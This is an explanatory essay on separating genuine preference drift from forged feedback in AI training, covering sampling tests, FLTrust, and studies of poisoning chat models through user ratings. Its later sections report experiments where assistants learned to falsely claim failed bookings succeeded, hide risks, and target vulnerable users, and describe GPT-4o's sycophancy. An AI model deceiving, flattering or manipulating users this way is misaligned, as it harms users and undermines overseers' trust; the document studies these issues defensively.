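$$N\ge\left(\frac{z_1\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+z_2\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{|p_1-p_0|}\right)^2 .$$

The square roots are the standard deviations of a single vote at the two rates. The values $z_1$ and $z_2$ set the chance of each kind of mistake, and both are 1.645 for a chance of 5%. For 60% and 48%,

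$$N\ge\left(\frac{1.645\times0.490+1.645\times0.500}{0.12}\right)^2\approx184 .$$

The assistant's operators can ask 184 trusted people and conclude that opinion has moved if no more than 99 choose A. Correcting for votes coming in whole numbers raises the required sample to about 192 people. The forger can add 200 votes or 200,000 without affecting this test, because none of them enter the trusted sample.

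A fresh sample also limits the loss in the argument about two worlds with identical votes, where A's support really fell from 60% to 40% in one world and only appeared to in the other. Telling 60% from 40% takes 65 trusted votes. If collecting them takes a week and 1,000 ordinary votes arrive in that time, any learner still loses at least 100 in one of the worlds. But the loss need not continue after that week, even if the attacker can forge votes indefinitely.

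The calculation of 184 assumes that the fall is either entirely real or entirely forged. But an attack may coincide with a real change, in which case the true rate could be anywhere in the identified set.

| True rates to tell apart | What the comparison decides | Fresh trusted votes |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 35% | No change, or a large fall that forgers partly hid | 41 |
| 60% and 48% | No change, or the whole fall is real | 184 |
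| 60% and 54% | No change, or half of the fall is real | 735 |
| 54% and 48% | Half of the fall is real, or all of it | 749 |
| 52% and 48% | Which answer the majority prefers | 1,689 |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of votes needed. The last row matters because showing that opinion has moved doesn't show that B is now ahead. If 48% of 184 trusted people choose A, the margin of error is about seven points either way, so A may still have a majority.

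The ordinary votes may add very little once a trusted sample exists. For data with a limited range, such as votes, *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates* proves that a simple rule is as good as any other, up to a constant factor. The rule picks a cutoff $t$, uses only the votes whose chance of being forged is at most $t$, and averages them. The squared error is then of order

$$\frac{1}{N(t)}+t^2,$$

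where $N(t)$ is the number of votes used. The table leaves out constants.

| Votes in the average | Typical error |
|---|---|
| 100 trusted votes | 10 points |
| Those and 500 votes from long-standing accounts, with a 5% chance of forgery | 6 points |
| All of those and 100,000 other votes, with a 20% chance of forgery | 20 points |

The 500 votes help, but the 100,000 make the estimate worse. Large untrusted datasets are more useful for learning many quantities, as in the results on lists, than for estimating a single share.

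### On a schedule or after an alarm

Checking more often shortens the time that an attack or a real change can go unnoticed, but the total number of votes needed rises faster than the number of checks. If each weekly check had a 5% chance of a false finding, the checks would wrongly report a change two or three times a year on average. To keep the chance of any false finding at 5% over the whole year, each check needs a stricter threshold and more votes.

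| Checks per year | Trusted votes per check | Trusted votes per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 184 | 184 |
| 4 | 256 | 1,000 |
| 12 | 311 | 3,700 |
| 52 | 381 | 20,000 |

Operators could use fewer trusted votes by checking only after an alarm, for example when A's share moves by more than five points in a week. But about 84 forged votes among 1,000 are enough to set off that alarm, and each check uses 184 trusted votes. An attacker could exhaust the supply of trusted votes with false alarms and then start the real attack. The alarm also doesn't go off when forged votes hide a genuine fall in support, because the recorded share stays level.

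A mixed scheme avoids the main drawbacks of both approaches. The operators could collect about 20 trusted votes a week at random times and add extra votes after an alarm, up to a monthly cap on the extras. The random timing makes it harder for a forger to pause just before a check so that the ordinary and trusted votes agree. Weekly sampling also catches changes that cause no alarm, but slowly, because collecting 184 votes takes about nine weeks. Some of those votes will be from before the change and will pull the result towards the old rate.

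### Does the change appear in every source?

Ordinary votes are more informative when the origin of each one is recorded. Suppose the assistant receives 200 votes a week from each of five sources: a website, a phone app, two partner companies and a panel of paid raters. If support for A has really fallen to 48%, its share should be near 48% in all five. If an attacker has taken over one source and uses it to vote only for B, A has 0% in that source and 60% in the other four. A's overall share is 48% in both cases, but the median of its five shares is about 48% in the first and 60% in the second.

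An attacker has to distort at least three of the five sources to force down the median. If an attacker has a 10% chance of controlling each source, independently of the others, the chance of controlling three or more is about 0.9%. But if one stolen password gives access to all five, the chance is 10% again. The protection therefore comes from securing each source separately, and dividing one stream of votes into five labelled parts adds no protection.

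An attacker who can reach every source can shift the median without taking over any of them. Forty forged votes for B among the 200 in each source bring B's share to 48% everywhere, just as a real change would. The median also misses genuine changes that begin in one or two sources, for example because the phone app attracts younger users.

Operators can combine this test with a trusted sample by estimating A's support five times, leaving out a different source each time, and comparing each estimate with the fresh trusted votes. If the estimate comes close to the trusted rate only when one particular source is left out, that source needs investigation. Its labels may still reflect genuinely different preferences, so a mismatch alone doesn't prove forgery.

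### A trusted dataset on the server

*FLTrust* applies a similar check to every update in *federated learning*, where many phones help train a shared model without sending their data to the server. Each phone trains the model on its own data and returns an *update*, a list of changes to the model's parameters. The usual method averages these updates, so one malicious phone can control the average by sending an enormous update.

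Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, give the server a small clean *root dataset*, with 100 examples by default. Each round has four steps:

1. The server trains the model on the root dataset to get its own update, $g_0$.
2. It gives each phone's update $g_i$ a trust score, $\max\{0,\cos(g_i,g_0)\}$. The cosine is 1 if the two updates point in the same direction and negative if they point in opposing ones.
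3. It rescales every phone's update to the length of $g_0$.
4. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by their trust scores.

In a test on handwritten digits, a model trained only on the root data got 21% of digits wrong. Training with the phones as well cut the error to 5%, or 6% under an attack designed to defeat FLTrust. Three earlier methods without trusted data had errors of 23%, 43% and 91% under attacks designed to defeat them. Across six datasets, even when 40% to 60% of the phones were malicious and used the attack tailored to FLTrust, it stayed about as accurate as ordinary training with no attack.

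All the steps mattered. Without the rescaling, an attack that sends oversized updates raised the error on the digits to 94%. The tailored attack had the same effect when the server also included its own update in the average with a trust score of 1.

Cao and colleagues also prove a limit on the error for any number of malicious phones. But the limit grows with $\sqrt{d/|D_0|}$, where $d$ is the number of parameters and $|D_0|$ is the size of the root dataset, so it is too loose to guarantee much for a large model with 100 root examples. The proof also requires a simpler kind of loss function than neural networks have. The evidence for FLTrust is therefore mostly experimental.

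The proof assumes that the root data and the phones' data come from the same distribution, and drift breaks this assumption. If the root dataset was collected when people preferred A, and updates from honest phones now push the model towards B, those updates may get a trust score of zero. An attacker who keeps pushing towards A would get full weight.

Cao and colleagues tested biased root data by drawing an increasing share of the root examples from a single digit, but they didn't test drift.

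| Share of root examples from one digit | Error without an attack | Error under the tailored attack |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (no bias) | 5% | 6% |
| 40% | 6% | 8% |
| 60% | 8% | 13% |
| 80% | 11% | 90% |
| 100% | 80% | 90% |

The 80% row suggests a danger for operators with an ageing root dataset. The model may still work fairly well in normal use, so they see no reason to replace the data until an attack makes the model useless.

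### What a signed record proves

A *digital signature* protects the record of a vote's origin. The voter's device computes it from the vote and a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key approved this exact vote. If the signed record includes the question and a serial number, nobody can attach the vote to another question or count it twice.

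Signatures are most useful against an attacker inside the pipeline, who could otherwise change A votes to B. If 48% of the observed votes are for A and a fifth of all observed votes are forged, the identified set for A's true share is 28–68% when the attacker can change votes. It shrinks to 35–60% if signatures leave the attacker able only to add votes from fake accounts.

An insider can also delete votes, and the signatures on the remaining votes will still be valid. If 600 people chose A and 400 chose B, deleting 231 votes for A lowers its share from 60% to 48%. Numbering the votes consecutively or giving each voter a receipt can reveal that votes are missing.

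However, provenance shows only where a vote came from. Someone who prefers A but accepts five dollars to vote for B produces a valid record. A thief with a stolen phone can also produce one, because the signature identifies the key, not the person using it.

### When trusted people don't represent the users

Trusted raters are often chosen for convenience. Cao and colleagues mention that Google had employees type on its phone keyboard to create a root dataset. Employees are unlikely to forge data, but their preferences may not change when users' preferences do. If users' preferences have changed but the trusted raters still prefer A at the old rate of 60%, a larger sample of those raters only makes the operators more confident in the wrong conclusion.

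Even a partial mismatch can cause this mistake. Suppose younger people make up half of the users, and their support for A falls from 60% to 36%, while older users stay at 60%. Overall support is now 48%. If only a fifth of the trusted raters are young, support among the trusted raters is about 55%, and the test with 184 votes wrongly indicates an attack 62% of the time. Operators can correct for age if they record it, but not for a difference they don't know about.

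Drawing accounts at random gives a more representative sample, but the sample isn't trusted until someone checks who is behind the accounts. If a fifth of all votes come from fake accounts, about a fifth of the votes in a random sample will too.

These checks can compromise privacy, since a record of who preferred what, and when, may reveal someone's politics or health. Some people will therefore refuse to take part. Suppose 40% of users refuse to identify themselves, and support for A among them falls to 30% while staying at 60% among the rest. Overall support is then 48%, but the trusted sample, which excludes them, still shows 60%. Operators can reduce the privacy risk by storing only the broad source of each vote, but this also removes detail that could expose an attack. Federated learning with FLTrust still carries some privacy risk, because the server has to inspect each phone's update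 separately, and an update can reveal something about the data behind it.

A small sample is also cheap to bribe. If true support for A is 60%, about 110 of the 184 trusted raters should choose it. An attacker who pays 11 of those 110 to switch to B has an even chance of making the fall in support look real, and paying 22 succeeds about 95% of the time. Faking the fall in the ordinary votes took 200 forgeries. Choosing new raters for each check and keeping their names secret makes them harder to find in advance, but doesn't help if an attacker has already bribed a similar share of all users.

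### New users without a history

Checking where labels come from puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage because they have no track record. Suppose 700 of this week's votes come from established accounts, with 60% for A, and 300 come from new accounts, with only 20% for A. A's overall share is 48%, and the change appears only among the new accounts, which looks suspicious. The new accounts could be 300 real newcomers with different tastes, or 100 real newcomers who share the old taste and 200 fake accounts that vote for B.

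If the assistant ignores new accounts, it is safe from this attack but can't learn from a new audience. If it waits for new accounts to build a history, it learns late, and a patient attacker can build histories too.

The operators can instead check whether the new accounts belong to real people, which takes far fewer checks than measuring their preferences. If two-thirds of the accounts are fake and the fakes can't pass, the chance that ten random accounts all pass is about one in 59,000. But some honest newcomers will ignore a request to verify themselves. If only half of them respond, half of the accounts would pass on average when all are genuine, and a sixth when two-thirds are fake. About 20 requests are enough to distinguish the two cases, provided the operators know how often genuine newcomers respond.

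## Chat assistants trained on users' thumbs up and thumbs down

A large chat service can verify only a tiny share of its raters. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and the company used their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to train the model.

### From a click to a training signal

Each thumbs up or thumbs down gives the developer a question, an answer and a rating. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out that users usually rate one answer without seeing another to the same question. DPO needs pairs of answers, so the team used Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which is designed for single ratings. KTO makes the model more likely than it was before training to give answers like those with a thumbs up, and less likely to give answers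 like those with a thumbs down.

Developers can collect other signals. OpenAI's tests also record which of two answers people prefer and how much they use the service. Code assistants log whether programmers accept, dismiss or edit a suggestion, as Sun, Du and colleagues describe in *FDI* (2024). Some discard code with syntax errors before learning from it, but that filter doesn't show whether the rater is honest.

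A developer can't tell from a thumbs up why the user was pleased or whether the advice later turned out well. As with Steam reviews, the ratings also depend on who responds, so the share of thumbs up can rise simply because fewer dissatisfied users click.

### What one user can plant

Users can rate only what the model writes, but they also write the prompts. An attacker who wants to teach the model an unwanted claim can prompt it to produce that claim, then rate the response.

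In experiments on Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with seven billion parameters, an attacker with no other access could make the model accept an invented animal as real, favour false financial news, or write code with a security flaw. These changes lasted, and they also appeared in responses to ordinary questions that contained none of the attacker's instructions. A few hundred ratings had a measurable effect, even among far larger amounts of honest feedback.

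The test was much simpler than a commercial system. The experimenters trained one small model directly on the ratings, whereas OpenAI combines ratings with other signals. A commercial service may also filter its feedback or limit how much one account contributes. The main test was multiple choice, and choosing a planted claim from a list is easier than producing it in an open-ended answer. Later tests added open-ended questions, but mostly used datasets of 1,000 to 5,000 labels, with the attacker supplying 10% to 40% of them. By comparison, if 1% of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users each rated one answer, 300 forged ratings would make up 0.006% of that week's total.

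### A share of the ratings or a number of them

Whether 0.006% is too little to matter depends on whether an attacker needs to forge a certain fraction of the ratings or a certain number of them. If the fraction matters, more honest data makes the attack harder, but if the number matters, a few hundred forged ratings work on a service of any size.

In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) measured the size of an attack as the fraction of comparisons altered. They tested 22 language models with an attacker who could edit the stored data directly, which an ordinary user can't do. In one test, they altered 3% of the comparisons so that a set phrase in the question would make the model mention a chosen brand, politician or political topic. Averaged over four such targets, the phrase raised the frequency of mentions by less than one percentage point in one model and by 82 points in another.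 Larger models were not consistently safer.

Fu and colleagues also report a log-linear relationship between the poisoned share and its effect. But in a dataset of fixed size, the share and the number of poisoned labels rise together, so this relationship can't show which of them matters. An experiment could separate them by holding the number of poisoned labels constant while adding honest ones.

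Theory gives a clearer answer for a simple kind of model. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, analyse an attacker who flips labels in a stored dataset before DPO training. The model scores each answer by a weighted sum of its features $\psi$. If the original label is $o_i=1$ when users preferred answer $a_i$ and $-1$ when they preferred $a_i'$, flipping it changes the gradient that guides training by

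$$\Delta g_i=o_i\,\beta\,\big[\psi(a_i)-\psi(a_i')\big],$$

where $\beta$ is a fixed setting of DPO. This change is the same whatever the model has learned so far. If the model gives the recorded choice a probability of 90%, the honest label pulls with a strength of 0.1 and the flipped one pulls the other way with a strength of 0.9. At 60%, the strengths are 0.4 and 0.6. The flip removes one pull and adds the other, so its total effect is always 1.

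The features have a length of at most one, so a single flip can change the gradient by at most $2\beta$. To make training end at a chosen model, the attacker must cancel $g^\dagger$, the gradient that the honest data would produce there. The number of flips is therefore at least

$$\frac{\lVert g^\dagger\rVert}{2\beta}.$$

Apart from a term that keeps the model close to its starting point, $g^\dagger$ is a sum over all the honest labels. If the dataset doubles with the same mix of labels, this minimum roughly doubles. Yang and colleagues also cite an earlier result that an attacker who adds comparisons must add a number proportional to the dataset's size. Both results suggest that the size of an attack is better expressed as a fraction of the dataset than as an absolute count.

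However, honest labels hinder an attack only if they are relevant to the change the attacker wants. Suppose the attacker wants to alter only how the model scores humour. Comparisons between equally funny answers contribute the same to the gradient before and after the change, so they don't make the attack harder.

The table shows how this affects an attacker who adds labels. It assumes that there are a million honest labels in total, that each subject has a separate score, and that 90% of honest users reject the attacker's answer.

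| Honest labels on the subject | Forged labels needed for a tie | Forged share of all labels | Forged share on that subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 0.0008% | 44% |
| 1,000 | 800 | 0.08% | 44% |
| 100,000 | 80,000 | 7.4% | 44% |
| 1,000,000 | 800,000 | 44% | 44% |

A fraction is the right budget if it refers to feedback on the same subject. On a subject that nobody else rates, such as an invented animal, the attacker has to overcome only the model's starting point. That resistance doesn't grow with the rest of the dataset, so the budget there is a count. (Flipping labels, by contrast, is impossible on a subject with no labels.)

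A developer who correctly assumes that at most 1% of all labels are forged is still vulnerable in the first two rows. Checking each subject separately would help, but 18 labels are too few for most statistical tests. Subjects also aren't fully separate in a real language model, because training on one can change answers on another. Yang and colleagues' exact result doesn't apply to more general models either, because the effect of flipping a label there depends on what the model has already learned.

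### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Sincere ratings can also steer a model badly. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By 27 April, OpenAI had decided something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. It began restoring the earlier version the next day.

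OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that a model update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI trains its models by scoring their answers on several signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. It believed that the update's changes had together weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, so they probably contributed to the increase in sycophancy.

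A small change in the weight given to user ratings can reverse an assistant's behaviour even if nobody rates anything differently. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer one point above a flattering one, while user ratings put the flattering answer three points ahead. If the ratings have 20% of the weight, the frank answer wins by 0.2 points, and if they have 30%, the flattering one wins by 0.2. OpenAI published no weights, and it called its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations, so the contribution of the ratings remains uncertain.

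OpenAI's usual automated evaluations had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI then promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let behavioural problems block a launch, even when user tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, to add an early trial for volunteers. In its first account, it had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. Neither account describes how the company screens ratings for forgery, but screening would not have prevented this mistake.

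### Feedback that the system itself has changed

People in OpenAI's user test responded differently to the new version because it gave them different answers, not because the approval was forged or their tastes had changed for reasons outside the system. More generally, a system can change its own feedback by altering what people see or what they want.

Williams and colleagues let a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, talk to simulated users, trained it on the users' ratings with KTO, and repeated the cycle. In one setting, the booking system returned an error when the assistant tried to book a ticket. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. The users still wanted a ticket as much as before, but their ratings rose because they couldn't see the error.

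In another setting, simulated users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as trying a cigarette. Those who did it enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The assistant learned to leave out the risks, and many more users went ahead. It raised its ratings by changing what users did and how they felt afterward.

When only 2% of users in a therapy setting rewarded harmful encouragement, the assistant learned to recognise them from their background and behaved normally with everyone else. This would barely show in overall ratings, because even if all of those users switched from thumbs down to thumbs up, the approval rate would rise by only two points.

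These results show that such training can produce harmful behaviour, but not how often it does so in practice. Language models played the users, and Williams and colleagues call the simulated feedback in the advice setting unrealistic. Extra safety training reduced the harmful behaviour only a little, and using another model to filter out harmful conversations sometimes led to subtler manipulation. Standard tests for sycophancy often missed the problem, which suggests that OpenAI's new tests may not be enough on their own.

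### Influence measured against doing nothing

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give a formal account of such influence. They describe a person by a *cognitive state* $\theta$, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. When the system takes action $a_t$, both the situation $s_t$ and the person can change:

$$\mathcal T(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t).$$

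The same action can therefore earn a different reward $R_\theta$ depending on which version of the person judges it.

They define influence by comparing the system with an *inaction policy* $\pi_{\text{noop}}$, which always does nothing. If $\xi^\theta$ is the sequence of a person's cognitive states over time, a policy $\pi$ influences the person when

$$P(\xi^\theta\mid\pi)\ne P(\xi^\theta\mid\pi_{\text{noop}}).$$

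In their example, an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want this, and the assistant loses 100 points the first time it does so. But seeing one turns him into a believer, and from then on he values each conspiracy theory at 100 points. If the assistant stops, Bob goes back to not wanting them. Bob the believer and Bob the non-believer would each like the assistant to follow his own preference permanently.

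Carroll and colleagues compare eight goals that a designer could set. The table applies them to Bob before he has become a believer.

| Goal | Whose judgement counts | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob as he is at each step | Converts him if there are more than two steps |
| Final reward | Bob as he is at the end | Converts him, even in a single step |
| Initial reward | Bob as he was at the start | Leaves him alone |
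| Natural shifts | Bob as he would have become without the assistant | Leaves him alone |
| Constrained real-time reward | Bob at each step, with influence forbidden | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic reward | Bob now, looking one step ahead | Leaves him alone |
| Privileged reward | A version of Bob that the designer chooses | Depends on the choice |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every possible Bob, each of whom must be no worse off than with inaction | Leaves him alone |

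Standard training on human ratings is closest to the final-reward goal, because people rate an answer after it has affected them. The goals that protect Bob have other weaknesses. If he had started as a believer, the initial-reward goal would keep him one. A myopic assistant may choose clickbait, which pleases people at once but loses their trust later. Forbidding influence, or requiring every version of Bob to agree, can leave doing nothing as the only permitted choice, and would rule out much of what a good tutor does.

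OpenAI's plan to reward long-term satisfaction could therefore help or harm. With a longer horizon, the system takes into account the later harm from clickbait, but it also has more time to benefit from changing people. If changing someone loses 100 points once and then gains one point per step, the gains make up for the loss after 100 steps. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for a person with two possible states who can't change back. If the changed person can be more satisfied on average than the unchanged one, a system that maximises real-time reward will cause the change, given a long enough horizon.

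### Why a test for drift or attack gets this wrong

Suppose a new version of the chat assistant gets people used to answers like B, and support for A falls from 60% to 48%. The voters are real, they come from every group and source, and the fall lasts. A test that can report only drift or attack will report drift. The system will then learn to give more answers like B, which strengthens the habit it created. Repeated retraining doesn't solve this, because people whose preferences the assistant has changed may sincerely ask for more answers like B.

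Fresh trusted votes don't solve the problem either, because they only confirm that people now prefer B. The operators also need to know what people would have preferred without the new version, which they can estimate by keeping a random group of users on the old one.

| Explanation | Support for A in fresh trusted votes from users of the new version | Support for A in ordinary votes from users kept on the old version |
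|---|---|---|
| Preferences changed for outside reasons | 48% | 48% |
| An attacker forged votes in both groups | 60% | 48% |
| The new version changed preferences | 48% | 60% |

Telling 60% from 48% by comparing two groups takes about 370 votes in each, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of missing a real difference. Even with that many votes, the group that keeps the old version may not be a neutral baseline, because that version may have shaped people's preferences too. Users in the two groups may also talk to each other, which would shrink the difference between them. And if the new version wins votes by hiding an error, as in the booking example, the last row looks the same as it would if people's wishes had changed. To detect that, the operators would have to tell some trusted raters about the error and ask them again.

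A test can also mistakenly report an attack when the system has changed only a small, vulnerable group, because their votes will look unlike everyone else's. Discarding those votes could stop the system from exploiting these people, but it would also lose their complaints about anything else.

OpenAI compared its new version with the old one and correctly found that people liked the new answers, but the comparison couldn't show whether the company should want people to like them. An assistant that teaches people to value frank criticism would produce the same last row in the table as one that gets them used to flattery. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about Bob. The influence on him can seem desirable when the same numbers are given a different story, so the mathematics alone may not determine which version of a person the system should serve.
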